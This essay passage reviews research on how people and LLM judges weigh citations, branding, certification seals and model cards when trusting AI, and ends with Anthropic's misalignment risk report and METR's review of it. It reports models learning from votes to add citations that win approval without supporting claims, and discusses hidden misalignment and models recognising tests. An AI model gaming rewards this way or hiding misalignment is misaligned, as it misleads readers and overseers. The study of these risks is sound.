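| Coefficient for | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
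| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, combined with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154, combined with irrelevant ones |
| Length of the answer | 0.33 | 0.141 |

Researchers gave little credit for the number of citations, but they preferred answers whose citations supported the claims and marked down answers whose citations didn't. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. Researchers might have marked answers down heavily for contradicting citations and hardly at all for irrelevant ones. Still, the public didn't significantly mark answers down for either.

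People also seem to differ in which sources they prefer. Voters in Search Arena favoured answers that cited community blogs, technology sites and social media, and disliked citations of Wikipedia. Four researchers who compared SciArena with commercial chatbots complained that the chatbots sometimes cited blogs and media articles, which the researchers considered less trustworthy.

In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues, in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), published a reanalysis of 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. They separated the number of citations in an answer from their diversity, which they measured with a formula from information theory:

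diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites one paper eight times scores 0, while one that cites eight papers once each scores 3.

Researchers preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with a rise of 1.8 percentage points in an answer's chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations was associated with a fall of 3.5 points. That fall can be reconciled with the small positive coefficient in the original analysis. If diversity stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer has already cited, which adds clutter without giving the reader anything new to check.

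The team found the same pattern in another dataset, ResearchQA, although it had only 169 usable comparisons. There, the expert judges also penalised answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list, a fault readers can spot without opening any sources.

### Knowing the field and being able to check

Expertise probably explains the difference between the two groups of voters. Someone who has read a paper can often tell from its title that it doesn't show what an answer claims. The tenant would have to find and read three law articles to learn the same thing. Expertise therefore makes checking easier as well as better, so the difference doesn't show that the public doesn't care whether citations are accurate.

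SciArena also made bad citations easier to notice. Both answers drew on the same 30 excerpts from papers, so voters could compare how two systems had used the same material. Voters also had access to the sources, but access alone can't explain much, because participants in Li and Aral's experiment could click on the references too. None of these studies varied expertise and access separately, so it remains uncertain how much each contributes. Hou and colleagues warn that experts can also judge citations lazily.

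If the effort of checking is the main obstacle, ordinary readers should judge answers better when someone else does the checking. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 21 crowd workers saw pairs of answers in which one was better by design, usually because the system had written it from relevant documents and not from memory alone. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. The better answer came with its supporting passages, links from each statement to a source, or a note that it covered several aspects of the topic. The weaker one came with a warning, for example that it had "no traceable origin".

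Workers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%) without explanations and in 165 (55%) with them. The rise is large, but the workers always judged the pair without explanations first, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted when the warnings appeared. Six of the 21 workers also supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

The experiment had no false warnings or false assurances, so it can't show whether workers were using the evidence or just following the label. A company might not label its own product as accurately. The workers' comments suggest that some were thinking about the evidence. On factual questions, they often relied on sources to decide. On subjective ones, such as which Marvel film is best, some dismissed sources as unnecessary, which is sensible because no source can settle a matter of taste. Other workers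 preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

### How votes can teach models to decorate

Developers also use preference votes to train models. In a common method, they collect people's votes on pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer, and adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers higher. The language model then learns whatever habits win votes, including ones the voters wouldn't defend if asked.

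The coefficients from the two contests give a rough idea of what this could do to citations. Suppose a reward model copied them exactly, and that each citation a system adds supports its claim with probability *p*. The average reward for adding citations would then be:

- Search Arena: 0.29*p* + 0.27(1 − *p*)
- SciArena: 0.155*p* − 0.154(1 − *p*)

With the public's votes, the reward is positive for any value of *p*. It is 0.27 if a system's citations never support its claims and 0.29 if they always do, so the system has almost no incentive to find the right source. With the researchers' votes, adding citations increases the reward only if more than about half of them support the claims. These calculations are only illustrative, because correlations in past votes don't show how a trained model would behave, and the two studies may have scaled their features differently.

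If developers trained systems on votes like the public's, citations would become less useful for telling good systems from bad ones, because both would learn to supply them.

Training can change which sentences models select as needing citations. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people to compare pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and choose the one that needed a citation more. People most often chose medical statements. The 11 language models they tested agreed with people at most 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the models chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did, and they had probably seen those sentences in training. They also chose fewer sentences with numbers, although numbers are among the easiest things to check against a source.

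The researchers then trained five models on about half of the human choices. Agreement with people rose by 9% to 12% in relative terms in three of them (the smallest model went from 50% to about 56%) and fell slightly in the other two. This use of the method is benign, since it aims to put citations where readers want them. But the people in the study judged only which sentence needed a citation, so a model could match their choices perfectly and still cite the wrong page.

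### Judges that can't open the sources

Experts are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge instead. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena and ResearchQA comparisons to four open models and analysed their choices in the same way as the researchers' votes. The models had the answers and the references but couldn't open the sources.

On SciArena, all four judges preferred diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. An increase of one standard deviation in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges, compared with 1.8 points with people. The judges could not tell whether the cited sources supported anything. On ResearchQA, experts clearly disliked mismatched citation numbers. The judges did not show the same clear dislike, even though they could have detected the mismatches from the text they were given.

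The team then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text alone. Wrong publication years or scrambled title words made every judge less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles lowered the judges' preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the four judges. Swapped addresses would arguably be worse for a human reader, who can still find a paper whose year is wrong but may not notice that a link leads to a different paper.

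The judges also penalised wrong past years more than future years, even though a future year is plainly impossible. The wrong past years may have made the research look out of date, in which case the judges were responding to how recent the references looked rather than whether they were correct.

These judges did respond to references, but they reacted most to damage visible on the page. The experiment didn't test invented references with sensible titles and dates. Such references would show none of the damage that the judges penalised, so the judges might miss them. A judge that could open the sources might catch them, and Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges that ability.

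Overall agreement between model judges and experts is limited too. When Zhao and colleagues tested language models as judges of SciArena answers, the best one matched the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, compared with about 82% for a second researcher from a similar field. The models tested in both studies are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

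An interface could also make checking easier by linking each claim to the evidence for it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built one called *PaperTrail* for researchers who use AI to read scientific papers. It breaks both the papers and the AI's answer into claims and matches them. The reader can then see which of the answer's claims the papers support, which they don't, and which of the papers' claims the answer leaves out.

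The team compared it with ordinary source citations, where clicking a highlighted sentence brings up the passage it came from. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each used both interfaces. They edited an AI-written summary of four papers about missions to Mars in one task, and an AI-written defence of one of the papers against a critical reviewer in the other. Both drafts were about 300 words long, and participants could question an AI system about the papers as they worked.

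| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the AI's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly lowered trust, but it didn't significantly change reliance or confidence. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

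reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The score excludes common words such as "the" and treats different forms of a word as the same. If a draft had 100 words left after that and a participant replaced 25 of them, the score would be 0.75.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people became more cautious but kept relying on the AI's text to avoid a tiring task. This is plausible, since the participants were unpaid volunteers aiming to finish each task in about 20 minutes. The participants also found PaperTrail significantly harder to use, and a cluttered screen can discourage people from acting on their doubts.

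But the reliance score counts changes whether or not they correct mistakes. Someone who checked every claim, found the draft sound and left it alone would get the same score as someone who accepted it unchecked. An editor who rewrote the draft for style would appear to rely on it less, even if she left every mistake in place.

The lower trust is just as hard to judge. All the answers came from the same AI model, so the study can't show whether PaperTrail made people's trust depend more on the quality of an answer or just made them more suspicious in general. Some of the suspicion may have been misplaced, since the system may label a well-supported statement as unsupported if it misses a claim in a paper. In the team's tests, the part of the system that finds claims in papers recovered 88% of the reference claims in one dataset and 62% in another. Researchers could test whether the extra detail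 helps by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many of them people correct with each interface.

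## Institutional names, logos and certificates

Few readers have time to check each claim against its evidence, so many judge a system by the institution that seems to back it. Suppose a tenant using an AI system sees a university's crest on the screen. The crest is only decoration, but she can't tell that by looking, because the same crest could mean that the university runs the system or that its law faculty tested and approved it.

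A decorative logo is evidence of almost nothing. A user can learn more from a true statement of who built or runs a system. She can look up how the provider's other products have done and find out whom to complain to. A well-known provider also has a reputation to lose. The name is weaker evidence of accuracy if the provider bought the model from another company. A certificate can be strong evidence of quality, but only if bad systems are much less likely to get one than good ones.

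There is little direct evidence about names and logos. The bar-exam experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the university's name. Two surveys provide more direct evidence, although neither randomly varied a name or logo.

### A university's chatbot compared with ChatGPT

In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and staff at a German university between March and May 2025. The university had recently introduced its own chatbot, which carried the university's name and visual design. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time, and the university had not trained it further. The main comparison covers the 116 people who used both chatbots at least once a month.

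| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Noticing invented or wrong answers | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Being careful about such answers | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant.

Both services used the same model, but they differed in more than branding. The university kept chats out of model training and processed data within the EU, so people had good reason to worry less about privacy. ChatGPT always displayed a warning that it can make mistakes, which may have led people to notice more of them, while the university put its warning only on the login page. ChatGPT also had web search and file uploads, and people used it more for private purposes. The survey always asked about the university's chatbot first, and the researchers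 recruited people through that chatbot's landing page, which probably attracted those who liked it. They acknowledge that the study can't establish what caused the differences in responses.

Hannig and colleagues found no significant sign that the gap in trust between the two chatbots was larger among people who trusted the university more. A larger gap would be expected if the crest worked by lending the chatbot the university's reputation. People who trusted the university more tended to trust both chatbots more, perhaps because they are more trusting in general. The gap also did not appear between 70 people who regularly used only the university's chatbot and 217 who used only ChatGPT, but that comparison is hard to interpret because people tend to keep using whichever system they trust.

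The researchers suspect that the branding and the missing warning made people underestimate the university chatbot's mistakes. On 50 questions that invite common misconceptions, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. Two equally reliable systems would differ by that much at least a fifth of the time. In another test, with 10,000 examples, the university's chatbot was slightly better at recognising false answers (71.9% accuracy against 70.1%). These results give little evidence that it was less reliable than ChatGPT, and no good evidence that it deserved more trust on accuracy.

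Some people may have misunderstood what the university's name meant. The survey ended with five true-or-false statements about the chatbot, including a false one that it offered models trained by the university. Only 22% of those who used both chatbots got all five right, and 15% got none right.

### Trust in government and in domestic AI

For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China about ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese system, between February and April 2025. Participants rated how competent and reliable each system was (cognitive trust). They also rated affective trust, with statements such as being willing to share their feelings with the system. The survey also measured trust in the government and the Communist Party, including their handling of AI.

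| Kind of trust (1 to 5) | Trust in government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

"Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average. People who trusted the government more gave DeepSeek a larger advantage, especially in affective trust.

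Factors other than DeepSeek's origin may explain the result. DeepSeek may have suited Chinese speakers better, and ChatGPT may have seemed unreliable or risky because people in China have to get around restrictions to use it. Showing people the same answers under randomly assigned names would be a better test.

The German sample was too small to confirm the apparent conflict with the Chinese result. Hannig and colleagues estimated that each extra point of trust in the university widened the gap between the chatbots by 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.23. In the Chinese survey, each extra point of trust in government widened the gap by about 0.14 points for cognitive trust and 0.22 for affective trust, both within the German interval.

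People who correctly believe that their government polices AI companies well have a reason to prefer a domestic system. Neither survey tested whether respondents were right about the institutions they trusted.

### Certification labels

Certificates are supposed to spare people that guesswork, but it's unclear whether they raise trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier studies with different results. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) found that certification labels raised users' trust in AI, while Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found no evidence of an increase. The results may differ because labels have most effect on systems that people already find moderately trustworthy, and less on systems that seem very good or very bad. Higher trust would be a good result only if the labels went to better systems.

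Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about prototype labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. The labels gave image-recognition models coloured grades for qualities such as accuracy and energy use. One data scientist said of AI, "if it has a university stamp on it, it seems more trustworthy". But nearly half the interviewees worried that a labelling authority might not be objective. One thought it could take bribes, and another pointed out that people had cheated with organic food labels.

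An independent certifier was the most popular option, though the interviewees couldn't agree on who it should be. Some preferred open access to the labelling method so they could check the results themselves. Another cared more about how well a system worked than about who had published it. These people had volunteered to talk about labels, so they were probably more alert to the problems than most users.

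Some readers misread the certification labels. One took "robustness" to mean that a model rarely made things up, when it referred to how well the model performed on deliberately altered inputs. A reader can therefore trust an honest certificate too much because she misunderstands what the certifier tested.

### Web privacy seals and adverse selection

Privacy seals on websites show how a certificate can become a warning sign. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged websites to certify their privacy practices and let them display its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were safer than others.

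Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested about half a million popular sites. The software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also used a virtual computer to install any programs the site offered and scan for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
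|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About one in 264 untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with one in 591 trustworthy sites. Trustworthy sites were therefore only about 0.45 times as likely to have the seal as untrustworthy ones, so seeing it should have lowered a visitor's confidence in the site. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, so visitors didn't need to avoid them all. The difference remained significant when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

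Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the parties most eager to accept an offer are the ones it should exclude. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous shop would gain only $3,000 from it because customers already trust the shop, while an unknown site that sells its visitors' email addresses would gain $10,000. If the certifier hardly checks, only the unknown site has a reason to buy the seal. A strict inspection would change this because the site would have to stop selling addresses to qualify. The seal would then cost that site more than it costs an honest one, as Spence's theory requires.

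In practice, Microsoft and eBay also displayed TRUSTe's seal, but TRUSTe's checks seem to have been weak. It relied mainly on companies' own assessments of their practices. Its fees of up to $7,999 a year came from the companies it certified, so refusing one meant losing income. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. Its terms barred users from relying on its certificates.

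If everyone had known this, TRUSTe's seal would have lost its value and companies would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that it survived because some users were naive and others were slow to learn. Trustworthy early members gave the seal a good name, and worse sites could then profit from it. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had no ratings from earlier years, so he had to assume that sites hadn't changed.

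BBBOnLine's stricter seal did better. It required companies to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three sites with the seal were untrustworthy, but with so few cases, its advantage wasn't statistically significant. If its members had been no better than other sites, a result this good would have occurred by chance about 7% of the time. The checks were also slow, and the organisation later closed the programme to new applicants, so thorough certifiers may struggle to compete with less careful ones.

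TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that all the others had to make changes before getting the seal. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. That objection is fair, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could flood people with messages and still deserve its seal. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a sign of generally good conduct, though he presents no survey to show it. TRUSTe also conceded that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

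Several years later, the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe responded that these were less than 10% of its reviews in that period, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. It settled the case in 2014 for $200,000. Visitors couldn't tell from a site's seal whether TRUSTe had skipped that site's review.

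### The argument for trusting oversight

Even so, people can't check everything themselves. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public should be able to rely on institutions to keep AI trustworthy. Their argument has four premises:

1. Members of the public can't judge AI systems one by one. They lack the expertise, there are too many systems, and people often don't know that a system is affecting them.
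2. In complex societies, people cope with this kind of problem by trusting a system of rules and safeguards instead of assessing each person or product within it.
3. People come to trust such a system when they can see it working. They need to recognise its signs, see it punish those who break its rules, and believe that someone has the power to enforce them.
4. AI doesn't yet have such a system, because companies follow ethical guidelines voluntarily and write most documentation for their own use.

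Some researchers conclude that public trust should rest on outside regulators who can inspect AI systems and enforce the rules. Developers' documentation should give those regulators the facts they need, since most of the public couldn't interpret it.

Knowles and Richards use "institution" to mean the whole system of rules and enforcement that governs organisations using AI, not a company or a university. Their argument therefore doesn't support trusting a logo alone, however respected its owner. They also warn that widespread self-certification by companies would damage trust.

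The experiments on citations and charts mostly support the claim that people can't judge AI systems for themselves, and some faults show up only when someone compares many cases. But the claim is too strong for people who know they are using AI, as did the 333 of 526 people in Hannig and colleagues' survey who used ChatGPT at least once a month. They can check some of the answers they get, as when a tenant who can't audit her AI legal assistant looks up a notice period.

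People rely on institutions, but whether they should depends on how well each institution works. Knowles and Richards give the example of a doctor's white coat. Anyone can buy one, so it is a useful sign only because hospitals control who treats patients and doctors can lose their licences. AI may be harder to police than medicine. Knowles and Richards note that discrimination by an AI system is difficult to detect, so victims are less likely to go to court. They also say that computer users don't worry about the chips inside. But a faulty chip will often crash the computer, so it is easier to notice than bias in a model, which can run smoothly for years.

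Their account of how trust grows is the weakest part of the argument. It explains what makes people trust a system, but a convincing show of enforcement could have the same effect as real enforcement. For instance, they suggest that simply making it clear that developers document their AI could help, because someone with the right skills could then examine it. Unless somebody does examine it, publicizing the documentation is a superficial credibility signal. They are more careful about certificates, which they endorse only when based on a genuine audit.

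AI is subject to more enforceable rules than it was in 2021, because the EU has since passed its AI Act. Fischer and colleagues note, however, that the Act doesn't generally require certification.

Knowles and Richards go further and propose that explaining AI's inner workings to the public would erode trust, because it would imply that people have to check the AI themselves. They offer no experiment to support this, and several experiments have found that explanations raise trust, at least in the system being explained. Their case for writing documentation for auditors is stronger. Auditors would need agreed measures of qualities such as fairness, and a record of past rulings to keep their decisions consistent. They would also need access to the model and its decisions, because a developer's account could make an unfair model look fair to an auditor as easily as to a customer.

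Enforcement also has to make cheating unprofitable. TRUSTe's $200,000 settlement came to less than $200 for each missed review. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, consumer groups called the sum "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC replied that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. If so, TRUSTe kept some of the money for work it hadn't done.

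## What model documentation contains and what it leaves out

Auditors and regulators start from what developers write about their systems, and a buyer who can't afford an auditor may have no other information. The quality of this documentation therefore matters even if most of the public never reads it.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), largely to get developers to publish test results for separate groups of people. A card for a face-analysis system, for example, should give its error rates by age, gender and skin type, and for combinations such as older women with dark skin. An overall score can hide a failure in one group, as the bar-exam model's 93.7% accuracy did.

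Caut, Zenebe and colleagues (2026), in *What You Prompt Is What You Get*, list the nine sections of the original model card format: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Four of these concern testing. "Factors" are the groups and conditions that might change the results, and "quantitative analyses" are the results themselves. The format relies on developers to report all this honestly and doesn't require anyone to check it.

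### Which sections developers fill in

*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) is the best-known survey of model documentation. The cards came from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and readers need the last two most when deciding whether to trust a model.

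The gaps also appear in unusually thorough cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) started with 1,000 of the most popular models on Hugging Face. They kept English cards with at least 1,000 words of description, at most one per organisation, which left 48. A language model sorted each card's content into a template based on Mitchell's, and the researchers corrected the result by hand. If a card had nothing for a section, the language model wrote "Not available", which makes omissions easy to count.

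| Section of the template | Cards that left it empty |
|---|---|
| Main intended uses | 0% |
| How to use the model | 0% |
| Caveats | 6% |
| Ethical considerations | 27% |
| Uses the model is not meant for | 40% |
| Reasons for choosing the test data | 60% |
| How uncertain the results are | 71% |
| Results for combinations of groups or conditions | 92% |
| Decision thresholds | 94% |

Nearly all these developers wrote a caveat, but only four of the 48 gave results for combinations of groups. Writing that a model may be biased is much easier than measuring whom it works badly for. Some of the gaps are harmless. For example, a program that generates pictures has no decision threshold (the score above which a classifier answers "yes"), so there is none to report. But a picture or speech generator can work worse for some people than for others.

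*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download and modify such models, so the developer has little control over what happens to them. Of the 500, 498 had a card and 425 stated a licence. The team found safety content for 376 models, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy setting out what people may not do with the model.

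The safety analysis, which relied on keywords, found terms about information security in the cards of 288 models and terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the cards of 256. A keyword match doesn't show whether the developer tested for a danger or only mentioned it. Chae and colleagues say that safety sections often consist of broad warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of which tests the developer ran, what failures it saw or what kind of attack makes the safeguards fail. Someone building a product on the model can't reproduce such a claim or plan around it.

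They also note that many developers now train models partly on the output of other models and that few disclose this in a standard way, a gap that hardly existed in 2019. A company that adopts such a model can't tell whether the model's behavior, such as which requests it refuses, came from its developer or from somebody else's system.

The number of safety terms in a model card depended mostly on which developer wrote it. Cards from Meta and Google contained many, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation. A long safety section may therefore reflect a developer's house style rather than how careful the developer is.

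### What the cards of popular models have in common

In a much larger study, *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) did find a link between documentation and popularity. They started with almost 2.7 million models on Hugging Face and removed recent models, very small ones and those with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. They then compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, once by downloads over the previous 30 days and once by likes.

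The median card for a popular model was about twice as long as the median card for an unpopular one, at 451 words versus 234 when popularity was measured by downloads and 483 versus 240 when it was measured by likes. Popular models' cards also had more code blocks and more links to papers and to code on GitHub, and they more often included a BibTeX entry, a ready-made citation for other researchers to copy. But the two groups overlapped a lot. If you picked one popular and one unpopular model at random, the popular model's card would be longer only about 65% of the time.

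These results are compatible with those of Chae and colleagues, who compared only the most downloaded models and counted safety terms instead of words. A longer card can easily have no more safety content than a shorter one, because a card can be long without containing a single test result.

Wu and colleagues also read 18 popular cards closely:

| Feature | Cards that had it |
|---|---|
| At least one block of code | 17 of 18 |
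| A link to GitHub | 16 of 18 |
| A link to a paper on arXiv, a site for preprints | 16 of 18 |
| A section on intended uses, limits, risks or misuse | 12 of 18 |
| A BibTeX entry | 8 of 18 |

A third of the cards did not discuss uses or limits at all, and the true share among popular models may be higher. The 18 cards had a median length of 1,038 words, more than double that of the popular groups they came from, so they were probably more thorough than most. The researchers used another keyword search to find discussions of uses or limits, so some of the 12 cards counted as having one may contain only a vague warning.

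Wu and colleagues stress that their results don't show cause and effect. A code example might raise downloads by helping people run the model. A link to a paper might help a careful reader check a claim, or it might reassure someone who never opens it. Most people in Ding and colleagues' experiment never inspected a citation. Helping readers and merely reassuring them would produce the same correlation with downloads. Downloads also don't measure trust or understanding, and many come from automated scripts.

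Some developers may also have improved their cards after their models became popular, which the study can't rule out because the team collected the cards and the popularity figures on the same day. A famous laboratory also has staff to write a long card, a paper to link to and a name that attracts users whatever the card contains. The researchers didn't control for reputation, but they found that these features, together with others such as model size, still predicted popularity among companies alone and among universities alone. The difference between types of publisher therefore can't be the whole explanation, though reputation could still matter because some companies are much better known than others.

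Liang and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none. Weekly downloads then tended to rise. This suggests that cards attract users, but it can't show which part of a card attracts them or whether the new users chose more wisely. A researcher could separate the effect of a card's information from the impression it makes by adding relevant paper links to some cards and irrelevant links to others, then comparing how many users each group attracts.

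Wu and colleagues end by advising developers to add runnable code, paper links and citation entries, among other things. Most of this would help users. But if everyone follows the advice, it will be even harder to tell from these features which developers are careful.

### What readers learn from model cards

There is very little evidence on whether model cards teach readers anything. The most relevant study is *Interactive Model Cards* by Crisan and colleagues (2022), who built cards that let readers try the model on their own examples. They interviewed 30 people, first experts and then analysts who used such models at work without formal training in them. Participants thought aloud as they explored ordinary and interactive cards.

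*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as showing that interactive cards better support users' understanding of how a model behaves. That reading is generous, because the study interviewed participants but didn't test whether they could predict the model's mistakes. Interviews are a good way to find out what confuses people and what they would like to see. But the lenders in Chromik and colleagues' experiment overrated their understanding, so participants' comments that a card is helpful deserve some caution.

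There is still good reason to expect interactive cards to help, because a reader who can type in her own question gets evidence that the developer didn't select. The tenant could ask the system about a notice period she has already looked up, and she would learn more from a wrong answer than from a page of general warnings. But she might also try three easy questions, get three right answers and become too confident in the system.

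A proper experiment would give one group model cards, a second group cards with the same length and layout but no useful content, and a third group no cards. It would then ask everyone which of two models suits a task and which inputs each model will get wrong. Without such experiments, the case that model cards inform people rests mostly on what the cards contain, and the surveys show that many lack the parts that would help most.

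### Cards written from papers and files

A developer used to need some knowledge of a model to write a convincing model card. Toma and colleagues tested MCGenie, a tool that writes model cards using a language model. They gave it the files published with each of the 48 models in their study, such as configuration files and any research paper, and asked it to fill in the standard template and cite its sources.

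To check accuracy, the team had two other language models compare each section with the files it cited, and used a third to settle disagreements. The models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had an average of 1.4 faulty sections out of 34. In about 60% of the errors, the card didn't match its source, such as by giving the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were unsupported guesses, and 17% were citations that the models couldn't confirm, in some cases because the researchers had shortened the files.

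A card that passes this check matches the developer's own files, but those files may be wrong. One card for the speech recognition model Whisper listed 80 frequency channels for processing sound, as the associated paper did, but the configuration file for that version gave 128. The jury could notice this only because the paper and the configuration file differed. If a paper overstates a model's accuracy and no other file contradicts it, a card that repeats the figure will count as correct.

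The generated cards were weakest on caveats, which depend most on the developer's experience. Human authors left caveats out of three of the 48 cards, while MCGenie left them out of 12 because it found too little information. Developers seem to learn some of a model's faults by working with it and mention them only in the card. MCGenie did fill in some sections that people had skipped, such as how the developer prepared the test data, presumably because the paper included the details.

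The language model invented content even when sorting existing text into the template. The researchers corrected invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 sections, including the ethical considerations section in 15 of the 48 cards. They describe most of these additions as vague and speculative and consider them low risk. The additions would also be hard to notice, because readers would expect vague remarks about ethics in that section.

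Zhang and colleagues set a harder task. Their benchmark has 2,541 entries, each linking a research paper with its code and its Hugging Face page. The system under test sees only the paper and has to write a card for the model or dataset it describes. Three language models then grade the card from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, faithfulness to the source and usefulness. A separate score for completeness measures how many sections of a reference card the system managed to fill:

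completeness = sections filled in both cards / sections filled in the reference card

The best system, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 for its model cards, with a completeness of 0.79. But language models had also written the reference cards. Two experts graded a sample of 100 and disagreed quite a lot about what a good card is, giving averages of 4.48 and 3.67 for one of the two sets of reference cards. The best system had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, and one of the three judges was another Qwen model. Both could have raised its score.

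Systems did well on basic details of the model and badly on ethical considerations, about which papers contain little information. Zhang and colleagues found that close agreement about ethics among the three models that drafted the reference cards mostly reflected a lack of evidence.

Neither study required anyone to run the model that a card described. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors in generated cards could lead to "misplaced trust" and recommend treating the cards as drafts for a person to check. Used that way, the tools could do a lot of good, since many models have no documentation. But someone can now skip the check and upload a model they have never tested, along with a complete card in the approved format, so a filled-in template is even weaker evidence of care than it used to be.

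### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

The companies that build the most capable models publish much longer documents. Their system cards report tests of a particular release. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they argue for a conclusion about how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: models acting against their developers' wishes in high-stakes settings, models automating AI research, and models helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

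The first of these sections appears substantive. It divides its argument into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. (A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.) It also lists reasons the argument could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude. But an ordinary reader would struggle to judge whether the evidence supports the claims.

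In October, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training models to behave well.

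Anthropic's report gives about 22 pages to the claims that hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent harm. A reader reassured by those pages could expect the next model to be low-risk too. But if the risk is low mainly because of what models can't yet do, it will rise as they improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

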